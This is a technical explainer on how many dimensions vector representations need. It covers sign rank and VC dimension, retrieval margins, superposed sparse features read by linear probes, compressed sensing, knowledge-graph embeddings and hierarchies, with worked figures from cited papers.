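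The first version of *Sign rank, VC dimension and spectral gaps* gives explicit examples from finite geometry. The simplest is a finite projective plane, a set of points and lines in which every two points lie on exactly one line and every two lines meet in exactly one point. Let the points be the inputs, and let each line give the concept "lies on this line". For any two points, there are lines through both, through only one and through neither, so the concepts label the pair in all four ways. No three points can be labeled in all eight ways, because if they lie on one line, no line passes through exactly two of them, and if they don't, no line passes through all three. The VC dimension is therefore 2.

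Alon and colleagues adapted Forster's argument to bound the sign rank of such tables. If every row and every column has Δ positive entries, and at most half the entries are positive, the sign rank is at least Δ/λ. Here λ is the second-largest singular value of the table with each −1 replaced by 0, and it measures how far the positive entries are from being evenly spread. In a plane with q + 1 points on each line, Δ is q + 1 and λ is √q. For q = 101, the plane has 10,303 points and as many lines, and the bound is about 10.1, so the table needs at least 11 dimensions. As q increases, the bound grows without limit while the VC dimension stays at 2.

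A low VC dimension means that a learner can pick out the right concept from few examples. Linear probes may still need a high-dimensional arrangement to read every concept, as the projective planes show.

The gap between VC dimension and sign rank remains even when some errors are allowed. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* (2026) studies a version of sign rank that allows signs to be wrong at a rate ε, for any ε below one half. This approximate sign rank can be lower than the VC dimension, but only by a constant factor that depends on ε. The paper also proves that tables with a low VC dimension can have a high approximate sign rank.

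Computing the sign rank of an arbitrary table is impractical. Alon and colleagues cite a proof by Bhangale and Kopparty that even deciding whether the sign rank is at most 3 is NP-hard, so an efficient method would also solve a large class of problems that have no known efficient solution. Alon and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that approximates the sign rank to within a factor of about n/log n. This is only slightly better than always answering n, which is off by at most a factor of n.

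Maximizing the margin is computationally easier than minimizing the dimension. *What relations are reliably embeddable in Euclidean space?* (Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta, 2019) shows this for a closely related problem about relations between items. Minimizing the dimension is NP-hard, but standard optimization methods can efficiently maximize robustness, the paper's counterpart of the margin. This is because, without a limit on dimension, the possible inner products between the vectors form a convex set, so any local optimum is also the best overall. The paper also cites a result that, in a similar problem, achieving the minimum dimension sometimes requires coordinates with exponentially many bits.

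### The margin in 2k + 1 dimensions

Under sign rank, a concept counts as separated even if the gap between yes and no inputs is far too small to use. Research on search systems has made this limitation precise. Many of these systems compute a vector for each query and each document, then return the documents whose vectors have the largest inner products with the query's. A table records which of the n documents are relevant to each query, and every query has k relevant documents. A query corresponds to an input, and "document i is relevant" corresponds to a concept whose probe is the document's vector.

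Bangachev and colleagues calculated the margin of the polynomial construction. They replaced the whole numbers 1 to n with evenly spaced numbers from −1 to 1, which keeps the high powers from becoming huge, and then scaled all vectors to length one. The margin they can guarantee in 2k + 1 dimensions is

(2n)^(−2k) × (2k)^(−1/4).

For 1,000 documents, this is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ if each query has one relevant document and about 10⁻²⁰ if it has three. The second figure is beyond the precision of standard 64-bit numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits, and language models usually run with only two or three.

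These figures are guarantees, so a better arrangement might have a wider margin. When k = 1 and each query has its own threshold, two dimensions are enough, and the n documents can be spaced evenly around a circle. The best query vector for a document points at it and gives it a score of 1, while its two neighbors score cos(2π/n). A threshold halfway between these scores gives a margin of about π²/n², or 10⁻⁵ for 1,000 documents. No other arrangement in the plane does better, because some document's two neighbors must be, on average, at least this close to it. This margin is wider than the guarantee for three dimensions by a constant factor, but it shrinks at the same rate as n grows.

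A wide margin protects against small errors and, as Bangachev and colleagues show, allows coarser rounding of the vectors. It also lets the same arrangement handle queries for more documents than it was built for. If every set of k documents is retrievable with margin γ, then every set of up to k + 2kγ/(1 − γ) documents is also retrievable, though possibly with no margin. For k = 100 and γ = 0.05, this covers sets of up to 110 documents.

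### The dimensions needed for the best margin

With unlimited dimensions, we can give each document its own axis. A query's vector is then the sum of the axes of its k relevant documents, divided by √k to give it length one. Relevant documents score 1/√k and all others score 0, so a threshold halfway between gives a margin of 1/(2√k).

This is close to the best possible margin if the table includes every set of k documents. Suppose an arrangement has margin γ with a threshold of zero. If the vectors of any k documents are given random signs, the expected squared length of their sum is k, because the cross terms cancel on average. Some choice of signs therefore makes the sum no longer than √k. For a query to which the documents with a plus sign are relevant and those with a minus sign are not, each of the k terms adds at least γ to the inner product of the query's vector with the signed sum.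 This inner product is therefore at least γk, but it cannot exceed the length of the sum, so γk ≤ √k and γ ≤ 1/√k. Bangachev and colleagues remove the remaining factor of two by using the spectral bound instead. They find that the best margin approaches 1/(2√k) as k grows, provided that k remains small compared with n.

Their main theorem shows that if an arrangement in any number of dimensions has margin γ, another has nearly the same margin in a number of dimensions proportional to (log n)/γ². The best margin for k relevant documents is of order 1/√k, so on the order of k·log n dimensions are enough. An older technique from signal processing reduces this slightly, to order k·log(n/k).

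The proof uses random projection, which multiplies vectors by a random matrix to map them into a lower-dimensional space. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, some such projection approximately preserves the lengths of a given set of vectors if the new dimension is proportional to the logarithm of the number of vectors.

1. For one query, multiply the vectors of its irrelevant documents by −1. A query vector of length one with margin γ exists exactly when every weighted average of the resulting n vectors has length at least γ.
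2. There are infinitely many weighted averages, but a lemma of Maurey shows that each one is within 1/√T of a plain average of only T of the vectors, with repeats allowed. If T is a large enough multiple of 1/γ², this error is small compared with γ.
3. Over all queries together, there are at most (2n)ᵀ plain averages of this kind, because each one is a choice of T documents and T signs. The logarithm of this number is T·log(2n), so a projection to a number of dimensions proportional to (log n)/γ² nearly preserves the lengths of them all.
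4. After the projection, every weighted average is still almost as long as before. By the first step, each query therefore has a vector in the smaller space with nearly the original margin.

The calculation does not use the number of queries, which can be far larger than the number of documents. With one query for each set of three out of 1,000 documents, there are 166,167,000 queries. The proof shows that the query vectors exist without projecting them. Earlier, Ben-David, Eiron and Simon (2002) projected both the queries and the documents and had to preserve every score between them. For the table of all k-document sets, their approach gives a dimension of order k²·log n.

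The theorem describes how the dimension grows but is of little use for calculating it in a particular case. To keep half of the best margin, the proof requires more than 10,000 × k × ln(2n) dimensions, even with the choice of T that minimizes this number. For k = 3 and 1,000 documents, that is over 200,000 dimensions, while giving each document its own axis takes only 1,000. The true constant may be much smaller, but the proof does not show this.

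Bangachev and colleagues also describe arrangements between the two extremes. With about 4.5k² dimensions, for example, they guarantee a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/n when k is large, compared with n^(−2k) for the polynomial construction. Below k·log(n/k) dimensions, their upper and lower bounds on the margin differ, so the exact trade-off is still open.

### A revised argument about search systems

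The difference between sign rank and margin changed a well-known argument about the limits of search systems. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single vector per query and per document cannot handle every combination of relevant documents. The first version of the paper based this on sign rank, proving that the dimension needed to rank all relevant documents above all irrelevant ones is either the sign rank of the relevance table or one less. Since relevance tables can have arbitrarily high sign rank, any fixed dimension fails on some of them.

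That proof is correct, but it establishes little about the case the paper emphasized, in which every set of k documents is the right answer to some query. The sign rank of the table for that case depends only on k. With 1,024 dimensions, the polynomial construction can separate every set of up to 511 documents from the rest, however many documents the collection contains. The current version of the paper acknowledges this and moves the sign-rank argument to an appendix.

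The appendix gives the sign rank as at most 2k, but the lower bound above shows that it is 2k + 1 for the table of all k-document sets. If each query has its own threshold, 2k dimensions are enough. Weller and colleagues also write that the construction needs infinite precision in general, but the margin calculated by Bangachev and colleagues suggests that it needs a finite but impractical amount, roughly 2k·log₂(2n) bits, or about 66 bits for sets of three out of 1,000 documents.

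The current version replaces sign rank with a bound that assumes a margin γ. Its proof depends on how many points fit in a ball when they must be a minimum distance apart. If two queries, with vectors u and u′, have different sets of k relevant documents, some document v is relevant to the first query but not to the second. With a common threshold t, u·v is at least t + γ and u′·v is at most t − γ, so (u − u′)·v is at least 2γ. Since v has length one, u and u′ must be at least 2γ apart.

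Now draw a ball of radius γ around every query vector. None of these balls overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ around the origin. In d dimensions, volume is proportional to the radius to the power d. If C(n, k) is the number of sets of k documents, then C(n, k) × γᵈ ≤ (1 + γ)ᵈ, which gives

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ).

Weller and colleagues evaluate the bound at a margin of 0.1. At that margin, it gives the following minimum dimensions.

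| Relevant documents per query | 50,000 documents | 1 million documents | 1 billion documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 17 |
| 10 | 39 | 52 | 81 |
| 20 | 73 | 98 | 156 |

These numbers are small compared with the 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions of the search models that Weller and colleagues tested. A larger k would raise them, but would soon make a margin of 0.1 impossible. For k = 100, giving each document its own axis yields a margin of 0.05, and a variant of the random-sign argument shows that no arrangement can exceed about 0.07, whatever the thresholds and number of dimensions. At a margin of 0.05, the bound for 100 relevant documents out of a billion is 562 dimensions.

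Bangachev and colleagues strengthened the bound by packing signed sums of document vectors, rather than queries, into the ball. They start with a large family of document sets in which any two sets share fewer than half their members. Each set has s members, where s is about k/8. For each set, they choose signs that make the signed sum of its document vectors short, as in the argument about the best margin. Each sum has length at most √s, but any two sums are at least γs apart. Dividing by √s puts the sums in a ball of radius one, at least γ√s apart. When k is large, this is much wider than the separation of 2γ between queries, so fewer points fit and more dimensions are needed. A margin of order 1/√k therefore requires at least order k·log(n/k) dimensions, which matches the upper bound. The bound of Weller and colleagues is lower by a factor of log k.

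For 100 relevant documents out of a billion, k·ln(n/k) is about 1,600. Whether 4,096 dimensions would be enough for the best margin therefore depends on a constant that neither proof determines. The size of the collection matters much less than k, since going from a billion documents to a trillion raises 1,600 only to about 2,300. By this measure, there is little theoretical reason to expect a search model to run out of dimensions just because its collection grows. The case against single vectors then depends more on queries with many relevant documents, on irregular tables of high sign rank, and on whether training finds good arrangements. Weller and colleagues examined that last question separately, with optimization experiments and a test dataset called LIMIT.

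## Sparse features stored as a sum of directions

Reading every feature with a linear probe takes about k dimensions when each input's activation vector can be placed freely, but nearly k², ignoring logarithmic factors, when every activation vector must be a sum of feature directions.

### Nearly orthogonal directions

Garg and colleagues model each feature as a value z_i between −1 and 1, with at most k of the m values nonzero on any input. They ask how small d can be if we can choose all the representation vectors a_i and probe vectors b_i, but every reading b_i·x must be within ε of z_i on every possible input.

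A probe's reading splits into two parts:

b_i·x = z_i(b_i·a_i) + the sum of z_j(b_i·a_j) over the other active features j.

The first part is correct if b_i·a_i = 1, and the second part is the interference. Any k features can be active together, so in the worst case their contributions to the reading all have the same sign.

To bound d from above, let each feature's probe vector equal its representation vector, and suppose that the inner product of any two different representation vectors is less than ε/k in absolute value. Then k active features together add an error of less than ε to any reading, so every reading is accurate enough.

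Random directions have this property if d is large enough. Set each coordinate to +1/√d or −1/√d by tossing a coin. Every vector then has length one, and the inner product of two vectors is the average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, it exceeds μ in size with probability at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is at most m²e^(−dμ²/2). Setting μ = ε/k and calling this chance δ gives

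d = (2k²/ε²) × (2 ln m + ln(1/δ)).

Since d grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of features can grow exponentially with the dimension when k is fixed. But ten times as many active features require inner products ten times smaller, which takes a hundred times as many dimensions.

For a million features, an error of 0.4 (small enough for a threshold at one half) and a failure probability of 0.01, the formula gives about 3,600 dimensions for k = 3 and about 40,000 for k = 10. With the same error and failure probability, 4,096 dimensions are enough for about 6 × 10¹⁶ features if two can be active at once, and for 8 million if three can. For k = 4 the formula guarantees only 2,800 features, fewer than the 4,096 that would fit if each had its own axis.

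### Why k² is nearly unavoidable

Garg and colleagues also prove that d must be at least of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k), so no choice of vectors can do much better. The proof works with the products b_i·a_j. Showing that many directions in a small space must overlap would not be enough, because overlapping representation vectors can still be read without interference, as in the "cat" and "happy" example.

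1. Write these products in an m-by-m matrix. Its rank is at most d, and its diagonal entries are all within ε of 1.
2. Suppose that 2k of the off-diagonal entries in row i were larger than ε/k in size. At least k of them would have the same sign. On an input with exactly those k features active, the probe for feature i would be off by more than ε. So no row can have 2k such entries.
3. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a matrix close to the identity must have high rank. If an n-by-n matrix has ones on the diagonal and every other entry is smaller than μ in size, its rank is at least of order log n / (μ² log(1/μ)), for μ between 1/√n and one half. Hence if d is too small, some off-diagonal entry is large. But one large entry does not contradict step 2.
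4. Apply Alon's bound separately to every set of r = m/(4k + 1) features. If d is too small, each of these sets contains two features whose interference, in at least one direction, exceeds ε/k.
5. Draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line between any two that interfere this much. Every set of r points contains a line, and by Turán's theorem such a graph has at least m²/(2r) − m/2 lines, which equals 2km. Each line corresponds to at least one large entry in the matrix, so some row has at least 2k of them, contradicting step 2.

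The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about log k. The proof leaves the constant in Alon's bound unspecified, so it does not give a minimum number of dimensions for a particular m and k.

### Thresholds and activation functions

Garg and colleagues show that, as long as k is less than √m, detecting a yes-or-no feature takes the same order of dimensions as reading a value to within ε, even though the probe's output only has to be on the correct side of a threshold. If each probe is scaled so that b_i·a_i = 1, an input with only feature i scores 1 and an input with no features scores 0, so the threshold is at least 0 and less than 1.

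If d is too small, some row again has 2k large entries, this time larger than 1/(k − 1) in size. If k of them are positive, those k features together score more than 1 although feature i is absent. If k of them are negative, then feature i and k − 1 of the others together score less than 0 although feature i is present. The probe is wrong in both cases. (The published proof covers only the positive case, with 1/k in place of 1/(k − 1). The difference affects only the constant.)

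A bias and a monotonic activation function therefore do not help either. A bias only moves the threshold. An increasing function keeps the scores in the same order, so if a threshold on its outputs separates the inputs with a feature from those without, some threshold on the original scores does too. The same is true of ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

An activation function can still reduce the average error in reading a feature's value. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) consider two features stored in one dimension. Suppose the features are positive when active and point in opposite directions, so that x = z₁ − z₂. Applying ReLU to x gives z₁, and applying it to −x gives z₂, except when both are active. As the features become rarer, the share of their variance that this decoder misses approaches zero, while the best linear decoder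 misses half of the variance.

### Decoding all the features together

A linear probe has the same weights whichever other features are active, whereas a decoder that estimates all the features together can identify which ones are interfering and correct for them.

Suppose that any 2k of the representation vectors are linearly independent, as randomly chosen directions are in 2k dimensions. Then two different lists of values, each with at most k nonzero entries, cannot produce the same x, because their difference would give a combination of at most 2k representation vectors that adds up to zero. So 2k dimensions are enough to determine all the features, but finding them could require trying every set of k features, and a tiny error in x could change the answer.

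Compressed sensing, a technique from signal processing, avoids the search by using slightly more dimensions. Among all lists of values that would produce x, it selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho showed in 2006 that, for suitable directions, this exactly recovers every list with at most k nonzero values. It requires on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions.

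*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that about 2k·ln(m/k) dimensions are enough for k active features out of m, given random directions and typical inputs with no negative values. For ten active features out of a million, that is about 230 dimensions.

The difference between k² and k therefore comes from linear accessibility, not from linear representation. A network could store features as a sum of directions too densely for linear probes to recover and still use them, if several layers together decoded them. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative algorithms of this kind, but the proof does not establish that trained language models do so.

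### Worst-case and typical interference

The k² bounds allow for inputs on which all the interference pushes in one direction. On most inputs, some of it cancels. A common heuristic treats the interference as random noise. The inner product of two random directions has mean zero and variance 1/d, so k active features produce noise with variance k/d. The largest of m such readings is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations from zero. Keeping it below one half requires

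d = 8k·ln m,

or about 1,100 dimensions for k = 10 and a million features, compared with 40,000 from the earlier formula.

Under the heuristic, the probes are no longer guaranteed to be right on every combination of k features. In 1,100 dimensions, for a typical feature, some set of ten others together raises its probe's output to about 1.3 when the feature is absent. The same approximation implies that even among random inputs, about 7% have at least one misread feature.

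Li and colleagues prove a precise version for normally distributed directions and a random set of active features. If the thresholds are at one half, then as k and m/k grow, the probability that every probe is right jumps from near zero to near one at exactly 8k·ln(m − k) dimensions. With ten active features and 999,990 inactive ones, a higher threshold works better because the largest chance interference nearly always affects an inactive feature. The best common threshold is about 0.71, which reduces the requirement to about 550 dimensions. These are limiting results, so the figures for k = 10 are approximate.

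Vompa gives an explicit bound for any fixed set of active features. Without noise from other sources, (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ) dimensions are enough. This is about 2,400 dimensions for the same error and failure probability that gave 40,000 earlier. But the failure probability now applies to a single set, chosen before the directions. There are about 2.8 × 10⁵³ sets of ten features, so an average failure rate of 1% would leave about 2.8 × 10⁵¹ sets on which at least one probe is wrong.

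The same bound covers every set if we divide the failure probability among the sets. For yes-or-no features this gives about 17,800 dimensions, fewer than 40,000 because it bounds the total interference directly instead of limiting each pair of directions. One factor of k in the k² comes from the variance of the noise, and the other from the logarithm of the number of sets, which is roughly k·ln(m/k).

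The right estimate for a trained network depends on its inputs. Ordinary text contains only a tiny share of the possible combinations of features, so a guarantee for all of them may be stricter than necessary. However, features in text do not occur at random, and training can adapt their directions to common combinations. Vompa points out that "Christmas" and "December" may have similar directions, which helps when they occur together but could cause errors on a phrase like "Christmas in July". An adversary could also search for combinations that make a probe fail.

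### Concepts built from the stored features

A vector that stores m features can make more than m concepts linearly separable. To read "both i and j are active", we can use a_i + a_j as the weight vector. Without interference, the score is the number of active features in the pair (0, 1 or 2), so a threshold near 1.5 works. A million features give about 5 × 10¹¹ such pairs. With a random set of ten features active and the best threshold, Li and colleagues' formula gives about 1,400 dimensions for reading every pair correctly.

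The theory was checked in simulations with 1,024 active features out of about 10¹². With 35% more dimensions than the formula requires, every pair was correct in 3,984 of 4,096 random draws. The same method also works for testing whether at least one feature is active or whether a majority are.

A linear classifier cannot compute the XOR of two features stored this way, in any number of dimensions. With all the other features fixed, the four possible vectors form a parallelogram, so the argument about the corners of a square applies again.

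### The cost of each assumption

The next table lists how many dimensions are sufficient to read a million features when any k of them can be active. In the first row, 2k + 1 is also the minimum for thresholds of zero.

| Placement of vectors | What the decoder must do | Order of d | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Separate every feature, with any margin | 2k + 1 | 7 | 21 |
| Free | Separate every feature, with nearly the best margin | k·log(m/k) | constant unknown | constant unknown |
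| Sum of directions | Read every feature linearly, on every input | nearly k²·log m | 3,600 | 40,000 |
| Sum of directions | Read every feature linearly, on typical inputs (heuristic) | k·log m | 330 | 1,100 |
| Sum of directions | Recover all features together, on typical inputs | k·log(m/k) | 76 | 230 |

The extra dimensions in the second row provide a usable margin. In the first two rows, the vector for a combination of features need not resemble the vectors for the individual features, so the network has to compute a suitable vector for each combination.

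Requiring the vectors to be sums adds a further factor of nearly k. This increase is not due to the margin, because sums of nearly orthogonal directions have a margin of order 1/√k, as does the best unrestricted placement of the vectors. The lower bound for sums also holds even if the margin can be arbitrarily small.

A layer can add a feature to the residual stream regardless of which other features are active. A million directions determine the vectors for about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ combinations of k = 3 features. Researchers can also try to change one feature by adding or subtracting its direction.

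### Representation vectors and probe vectors

The random construction uses the same vector to represent a feature and to read it. Garg and colleagues show that the two can instead be almost perpendicular. In a simplified version of their example, we start with nearly orthogonal vectors c₁, …, c_m of length one and append two coordinates:

- the representation vector is a_i = (c_i, 3, 0);
- the probe vector is b_i = (c_i, 0, 3).

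The extra coordinates contribute nothing to b_i·a_j, which still equals c_i·c_j, so every probe's output is unchanged. But the cosine between a_i and b_i is now 1/10, an angle of about 84 degrees. Any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two probe vectors. We can bring the angle between a_i and b_i as close to 90 degrees as we like by increasing the 3.

This matters when researchers use a probe vector to change a model's behavior. Adding a_i to the activation vector raises the reading of feature i by 1 and barely affects the others. Adding b_i raises the reading of feature i by 10 and every other reading by about 9. A probe can therefore be perfectly accurate even though its weight vector is a poor direction for changing the feature. Two features can also be read independently even though their representation vectors are almost parallel.

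Limiting the lengths of the vectors rules out such extreme cases. If no a_i or b_i is longer than L, the cosine between a feature's representation and probe vectors is at least (1 − ε)/L². In the example, L² is 10, so the bound allows a cosine near 0.1. When L = 1 and ε is close to zero, each feature's two vectors must nearly coincide, and the vectors of different features must be nearly orthogonal.

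The restriction is weaker at larger errors. With L = 1 and ε = 0.4, the cosine between a feature's two vectors must still be at least 0.6, but the upper bound on the cosine between two features' representation vectors is above 1, so it places no limit on that cosine.

### How many features the dictionary contains

All of these bounds take m and k as given. If different lists of features could describe the same activation vectors equally well, the number of features a network stores would not be well defined. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives conditions under which the number is fixed. In that paper, a dictionary is a list of directions together with the rule for when each is active.

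They assume that a dictionary of m features, at most k of them active at once, describes every activation vector exactly. They also assume that no combination of up to 2k directions comes close to cancelling out, so that a non-linear decoder can recover the features. Finally, they assume that every set of k features occurs together, with enough variation in their values. Under these conditions, no exact dictionary of any size can use fewer than k features per input, and one with fewer than m features must use at least 2k on some input. Any exact dictionary with the same m and k is the same dictionary with its features reordered.

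Peng and colleagues prove the result about smaller dictionaries by linking each original feature to the replacement features that rebuild its direction. Any group of up to 2k original features must have at least as many replacements, because its directions are linearly independent. If the new dictionary never used 2k features at once, any group of up to k original features would have at most 2k − 1 replacements. Together, these two facts would allow every original feature to be matched with a different replacement, so the new dictionary could not be smaller.

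For almost every choice of directions, shrinking the dictionary causes a much larger increase in the number of features needed at once. If the dictionary shrinks from m features to m′, with m′ still greater than d, some input needs at least 1 + (d − 1)(m − m′)/m features from the smaller dictionary. In 4,096 dimensions, if 1% of a million features are removed, some input needs at least 42, and if 10% are removed, some input needs at least 411. An exact dictionary with at most half as many features would need so many at once that a decoder could no longer recover them.

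The assumption that every set of k features occurs is unrealistic for text, and real dictionaries are only approximate. Peng and colleagues therefore tested a related prediction using sparse autoencoders, networks trained to approximate each vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. The prediction is that a growing dictionary should keep the most common features and add rarer ones.

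One study trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn texts into single vectors. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature autoencoders had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in each of the five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different data shared 26–59% of their directions. The overlap was at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

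These results are evidence for a stable core of common features, but they don't determine m. About 30% of the directions failed the matching test, and the larger dictionaries kept adding rarer features. The tests used the final outputs of embedding models, and Peng and colleagues leave residual streams to future work.

The largest autoencoders used 128 features for each input. If 131,072 features had random directions and 128 were active at equal strength, reading them all linearly on typical inputs would require about 8,100 dimensions, even with the best single threshold for all features. Compressed sensing would require about 1,800. The larger embedding model has 4,096 dimensions. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers chose the number 128 and real features vary in strength.

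Vompa tested whether non-linear decoding helps in practice, using autoencoders with 32 active features on one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B. Replacing the layer's activations with the output of a standard one-step autoencoder increased the model's prediction loss by 0.100. Matching pursuit, which finds one feature at a time and subtracts it before looking for the next, increased the loss by 0.041. Another iterative method, which updates all the features together, increased it by 0.132 after 16 steps. On an image model, both iterative methods did better than the one-step autoencoder.

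## How many dimensions a relation between two items needs

The sign matrix of a relation on n items has +1 in row i and column j if the relation holds from item i to item j, and −1 otherwise. If the items' vectors are the rows of a matrix X with d columns, the bilinear scores x·Wy form the matrix XWXᵀ, whose rank is at most d. A bilinear score with a threshold of zero can therefore separate a relation only if the relation's sign matrix has sign rank at most d. As with concepts, allowing any threshold reduces the required dimension by at most one.

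### Relations that need few dimensions and relations that need many

"Greater than" needs two dimensions, however many items there are. With the items numbered from 1 to n by size, item i can have the vector (i, 1). If the rows of W are (0, 1) and (−1, −1/2), the score for items i and j is i − j − 1/2, which is positive exactly when i is greater than j. One dimension is too few with a threshold of zero, because any two rows of a rank-one table have either the same signs or opposite signs.

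The table for "is the same item as" has +1 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else. This is the earlier table in which input j has only concept j, so its sign rank is 3 for four or more items. The vectors (1, i, i²) are enough because some W gives them the score 1/4 − (i − j)². The same formula works for "has the same nationality as" if i and j are the numbers of the two people's countries. That relation can hold for billions of pairs, so the number of related pairs does not determine the dimension.

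Swapping rows and columns leaves the rank unchanged, so a relation needs few dimensions if either its rows or its columns each have few positive entries. A person can have many children but at most two biological parents, so "is a biological parent of" needs at most five dimensions by the bound of 2k + 1 for k positive entries. "Is the birthplace of" needs at most three, because each person has only one birthplace.

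A relation with random entries needs many more dimensions. Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta prove that if each ordered pair of n items is related with a fixed probability p, the relation almost certainly needs at least on the order of H(p)·n/log n dimensions, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The counting argument based on Warren's theorem removes the log n factor from this bound. When one pair in ten is related, it gives a minimum of about n/40 dimensions, or 5,000 for 200,000 items. Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta also show that the margin is small, at most of order (log n)/√n, even with unlimited dimensions.

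### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph is a database of facts in the form (subject, relation, object). To answer a query such as "which countries are in Africa?", many systems combine the subject and relation into one vector and compare it with a vector for each possible object. The table for such a system has a row for every combination of subject and relation and a column for every object, so a single table covers all the relations.

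*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2026) shows that 2c + 1 dimensions are enough to get every sign right, where c is the largest number of correct objects for any query. The proof is a version of the polynomial construction from the section on sign rank. With the objects in a fixed order, each query gets a polynomial that changes sign wherever its answers switch between correct and incorrect. There are at most 2c switches for c correct objects, so the polynomial has at most 2c + 1 coefficients.

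The order matters because adjacent correct objects form one block with only two switches. If the list groups countries by continent, the African countries form one block, so a degree-two polynomial is enough for that query. With at most b blocks per query, 2b + 1 dimensions suffice. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so Badreddine and colleagues used a fast heuristic that places objects near each other when they answer the same queries. They calculated both bounds for four datasets, counting each relation in both directions.

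| Dataset | Entities | Average answers per query | Largest number, c | Dimensions, 2c + 1 | Dimensions after reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 3.8 | 4,364 | 8,729 | 1,185 |
| Hetionet | 45,158 | 21.7 | 15,036 | 30,073 | 7,105 |
| ogbl-biokg | 93,773 | 37.5 | 29,328 | 58,657 | 6,051 |
| openbiolink | 180,992 | 18.1 | 18,420 | 36,841 | 8,471 |

Their experiments used 200 and 1,000 dimensions, fewer than any of the bounds in the table. These bounds are sufficient, but the minimum, the sign rank, may be far lower. A few queries with thousands of answers determine c, although the average query has fewer than 40. Each of those queries could instead have its own dimension, where an object's coordinate is +1 if it is a correct answer and −1 if it is not. If only s queries have more than c′ answers, then 2c′ + 1 + s dimensions are enough.

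Bilinear models may need more dimensions because they must compute each query vector by multiplying a matrix for the relation by a vector for the subject, and the same subject vector must serve every relation. For two such models, Badreddine and colleagues cite a sufficient dimension that can be up to 2R times the sign rank, where R is the number of relations. They also warn that training may fail to find the polynomial arrangement even where it exists.

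One experiment tested whether rank limits real systems by replacing the usual output layer with a mixture of four distributions, which removes the rank constraint. The measure was mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the position of the correct answer. At 1,000 dimensions, the mixture raised it by an average of 0.035, 0.024 and 0.021 on the three larger datasets, but by only 0.002 on FB15k-237. This agrees with the theory, but if rank were the only obstacle, the gains on the larger datasets should have been larger at 200 dimensions than at 1,000, and all three were smaller. The new layer also included an extra small network. In one model on ogbl-biokg, adding that network without mixing raised the score from 0.801 to 0.821, and mixing raised it to 0.837, so more than half of the gain came from the extra network rather than from removing the rank limit.

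### Hierarchies

In a hierarchy, the relation "is above" can hold for a very large number of pairs, because the top item is above all the others. Gokhale, Indyk and colleagues (2026) show in *Compact Geometric Representations of Hierarchies* that three dimensions are still enough to represent this relation in any tree. They walk through the tree, finishing each branch before starting the next, and number each arrival at an item and each final departure from it. An item's descendants are exactly the items the walk reaches after arriving at that item and before leaving it for the last time.

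Let item u have arrival number s and departure number f, and let item v have arrival number r. The score (f − r)(r − s) is positive exactly when r lies between s and f. Multiplied out, it is the inner product of two vectors:

- as the upper item, u has the vector (s + f, −1, −sf);
- as the lower item, v has the vector (r, r², 1).

Suppose "animal" has the branches "dog" and "cat", and "poodle" is under "dog". The arrival and departure numbers are 1 and 8 for animal, 2 and 5 for dog, 3 and 4 for poodle, and 6 and 7 for cat. The table below shows the scores, with the upper item in the row and the lower item in the column.

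| | animal | dog | poodle | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| dog | −4 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| poodle | −6 | −2 | 0 | −6 |
| cat | −30 | −20 | −12 | 0 |

Only the four true pairs have positive scores. The block argument applies again because the descendants of any item form a single block when the items are listed in order of arrival.

The margin of this arrangement is of order 1/n², which is far too small to use in a large tree. If no item has more than 16 others above it, giving each upper item its own axis yields a margin of 1/8. Projecting that arrangement down to a number of dimensions proportional to 16·log n preserves most of the margin, by the projection argument of Bangachev and colleagues.

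Many hierarchies are not trees, because an item can belong to several categories. Gokhale and colleagues start with a set of trees inside such a hierarchy and count the extra links between items that the trees don't already connect. If there are k such links, 3 + k dimensions are enough. Each link has its own coordinate, which is large for every item that leads to the start of the link and every item that its end leads to. The product of the two items' coordinates is therefore large exactly when a path between them runs through the link, and it outweighs any negative score from the trees.

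Another of their bounds depends on treewidth, which measures how close a network is to a tree. A network of n items with treewidth t can be split into parts no more than half its size by removing at most t + 1 items. Repeating the split about log n times gives an arrangement with on the order of t·log n dimensions. For WordNet, a database of English word meanings, the treewidth is at most 37.

Hierarchies of n items can, in general, need a number of dimensions proportional to n. If half of the items are categories and the other half are members, any pattern of membership is possible, so the links can form any table with n/2 rows and n/2 columns. Most such tables need more than n/32 dimensions.

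### One vector per item or two

The tree construction gives each item two vectors, one for when it is the upper item and one for when it is the lower item. A probe on a network's activations usually has only one vector per item. Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta point out that we can join an item's two d-dimensional vectors end to end and reproduce the original scores with a W that pairs the first half of one joined vector with the second half of another. A single vector per item therefore needs at most twice as many dimensions as separate vectors. Conversely, we can turn a single vector x into two vectors, x and Wx, without changing the dimension.

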